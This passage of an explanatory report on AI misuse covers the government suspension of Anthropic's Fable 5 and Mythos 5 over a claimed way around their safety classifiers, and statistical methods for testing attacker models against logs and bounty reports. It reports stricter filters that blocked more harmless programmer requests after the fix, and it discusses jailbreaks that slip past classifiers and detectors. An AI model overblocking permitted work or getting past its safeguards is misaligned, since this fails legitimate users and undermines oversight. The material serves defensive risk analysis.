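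If Anthropic was right, the technique gave attackers almost no uplift, and closing access prevented almost no harm. A quick closure was easier to justify if the government was right that attackers had a way around the classifiers that separate the two models. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but its reported judgement is about the safeguards as a whole and doesn't establish what this technique could do.

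Financial Express also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. It was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and noted that it blocks access from inside China, although that wouldn't stop someone connecting from elsewhere. Because Anthropic retains logs for 30 days, it could have helped answer the question by searching every conversation since launch for the same pattern.

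Anthropic changed the classifier layer, and its account mentions no change to the underlying model. The company also announced a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

The new classifier reached users 19 days after the order. The repair took at most that long, since the classifier may have been ready earlier, but this is one real observation to compare with the one-month assumption. The developer in the safety case updates its classifiers every 24 hours, which looks optimistic for a repair that outsiders want to check.

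Legitimate users, including the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software, lost access to both models. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that programmers had more harmless requests blocked after the return than before. According to Bai, Anthropic had already admitted at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them. The company didn't publish a figure for the increase in false positives, so outsiders can't weigh the repair's drawbacks against its benefit.

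The models' return was also conditional. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* cites a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters. According to the letter, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and the department reserved the right to reimpose controls. A provider planning its responses therefore has to allow for closures it doesn't choose, which may be based on a different estimate of uplift from its own.

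### Comparing predictions with observed misuse

After release, a provider can start to replace assumptions about attackers with observations. Each source of data covers different parts of the attacker model.

| Source | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Routes attackers choose, tries per account, effects of bans | Attacks that no detector flags |
| Bounty reports | How often people find new jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that finders keep or sell, and the hours of people who found nothing |
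| Published misuse cases | Types of attacker, their resources and the damage they do | Campaigns that nobody noticed or chose to publish |

The most useful test is to write down a prediction before the data arrive, preferably just before the safeguards change. In the earlier three-route example, fraud was worth 5 to attackers, account takeover 4 and sabotage 1. A first batch of 100 attacks, split 60, 35 and 5, gave a rationality parameter of λ ≈ 0.61. If the provider then adds an identity check that lowers the value of account takeover from 4 to 2, the logit rule with the same λ predicts that 80% of the next attacks will be fraud, 13% account takeovers and 7% sabotage.

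Suppose the next 100 attacks are 76 frauds, 17 account takeovers and seven cases of sabotage. The provider can score each prediction by taking the logarithm of the predicted probability of each attack's type, then averaging over the 100 attacks. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Prediction | Fraud | Account takeover | Sabotage | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule, λ = 0.61 | 80% | 13% | 7% | −0.70 |
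| Same shares as last time | 60% | 35% | 5% | −0.78 |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | −1.10 |
| Best response | 100% | 0% | 0% | Minus infinity |

The small gap between the first two rows means that, over 100 attacks, the observed results were about 1,500 times as likely under the logit rule as under the assumption that nothing would change. Best response fails completely because it gave zero probability to 24 attacks that happened. That score is harsh for a rule that got the most common route right, so a provider might also score a version that allows for a few per cent of random choices.

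The provider then refits λ. The second batch alone gives about 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.68. This interval includes the earlier estimate of 0.61, so there is no sign that the attackers have changed, and pooling both batches gives 0.57. If the two estimates had been far apart, the provider should have checked its payoffs first. The identity check might have lowered the value of account takeover by less than the provider assumed, and refitting λ would hide that mistake.

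Closing a route completely is another way to test the logit rule, under which attackers who lose one route divide among the others in the same ratio as before. A provider could check this on its remaining models after a suspension like that of Fable 5. If most of the displaced attackers moved to one close substitute, the provider would need the nested version of the rule.

The provider can use bounty reports to test its estimated rate of discovery. Suppose the attacker model predicts two new universal jailbreaks in the first three months. Even if that prediction is right, there is a 14% chance of finding none, so that result would be unremarkable. The chance of finding six or more is less than 2%, so if that happens, the provider should raise its estimate and check whether someone has published a new kind of attack.

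Published cases are harder to use. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The second section's invented table of attacker types gave states a 40% chance of success per attempt. If "a handful" means four, the hackers succeeded against about 13% of their targets. If each of 30 independent attempts had a 40% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes would be about 0.15%.

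The attempts weren't independent, because the same group used the same tools on all of them. If an "attempt" means a whole campaign, the record is one success out of one. The modeller therefore has to decide what counts as an attempt before looking at the data. The case also doesn't show how many organisations the group would have broken into without the model, so the modeller can't use it to test an estimate of uplift.

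### Attacks that nobody detected

Logs contain only the attacks that somebody recognised, and the detection rate probably differs between routes. Suppose the provider in the example detects 80% of frauds, 40% of account takeovers and 20% of sabotage attempts. Dividing the observed counts by these rates gives the likely totals:

| Route | Detected | Detection rate | Estimated total | Loss per attack | Estimated total loss |
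|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 76 | 80% | 95 | 10 | 950 |
| Account takeover | 17 | 40% | 42.5 | 50 | 2,125 |
| Sabotage | 7 | 20% | 35 | 100 | 3,500 |

The corrected total loss is 6,575, compared with 2,310 for the detected attacks alone. Sabotage goes from the smallest share of the loss to the largest. The best-fitting λ falls from 0.55 to 0.26, because attackers were choosing low-reward routes more often than the logs showed.

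A provider can estimate its detection rates by having a red team attack the live system without warning the analysts. It can also compare the attackers it finds in its logs with those reported by victims and other companies. Suppose it finds 60 attackers in the logs and 20 through reports, with 12 in both. Its detection rate from logs is then 12 out of 20, or 60%, which suggests about 100 attackers in total. This estimate assumes that the two sources are independent. Clumsy attackers are probably more likely to appear in both, in which case the true total is higher.

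Neither method works well for a jailbreak the provider doesn't know about. Red teamers can only imitate attacks they can think of, and victims may never learn that an attacker used an AI model.

A period with no detected attempts is weak evidence that attackers have been deterred. If a provider expects five detectable attempts a year by a rare kind of attacker, it has a 29% chance of seeing none in three months even if the rate has not changed. It would have to see none for about seven months before it could reject the original rate at 95% confidence. If it detects only half of these attempts, it would need more than 14 months.

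A large drop in detected attempts can be hard to interpret. Suppose they fall from 40 a month to 10 after an update to the classifiers. The update may have discouraged most attackers, or attackers may have found a jailbreak that gets past the detectors, so that the logs now show only people who haven't heard of it. If both explanations predict about 10 detected attempts, the drop gives the provider no reason to favour either.

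Black-market prices for jailbreaks, which the developer in the safety case already watches, could help distinguish the two explanations for a fall in attempts. If the price rises while attempts fall, deterrence becomes more plausible, since a widely shared jailbreak would normally push the price down. Attackers may also have moved to a rival's model. That would lower the provider's own risk, but the provider would need other companies' logs to tell whether total misuse had fallen.
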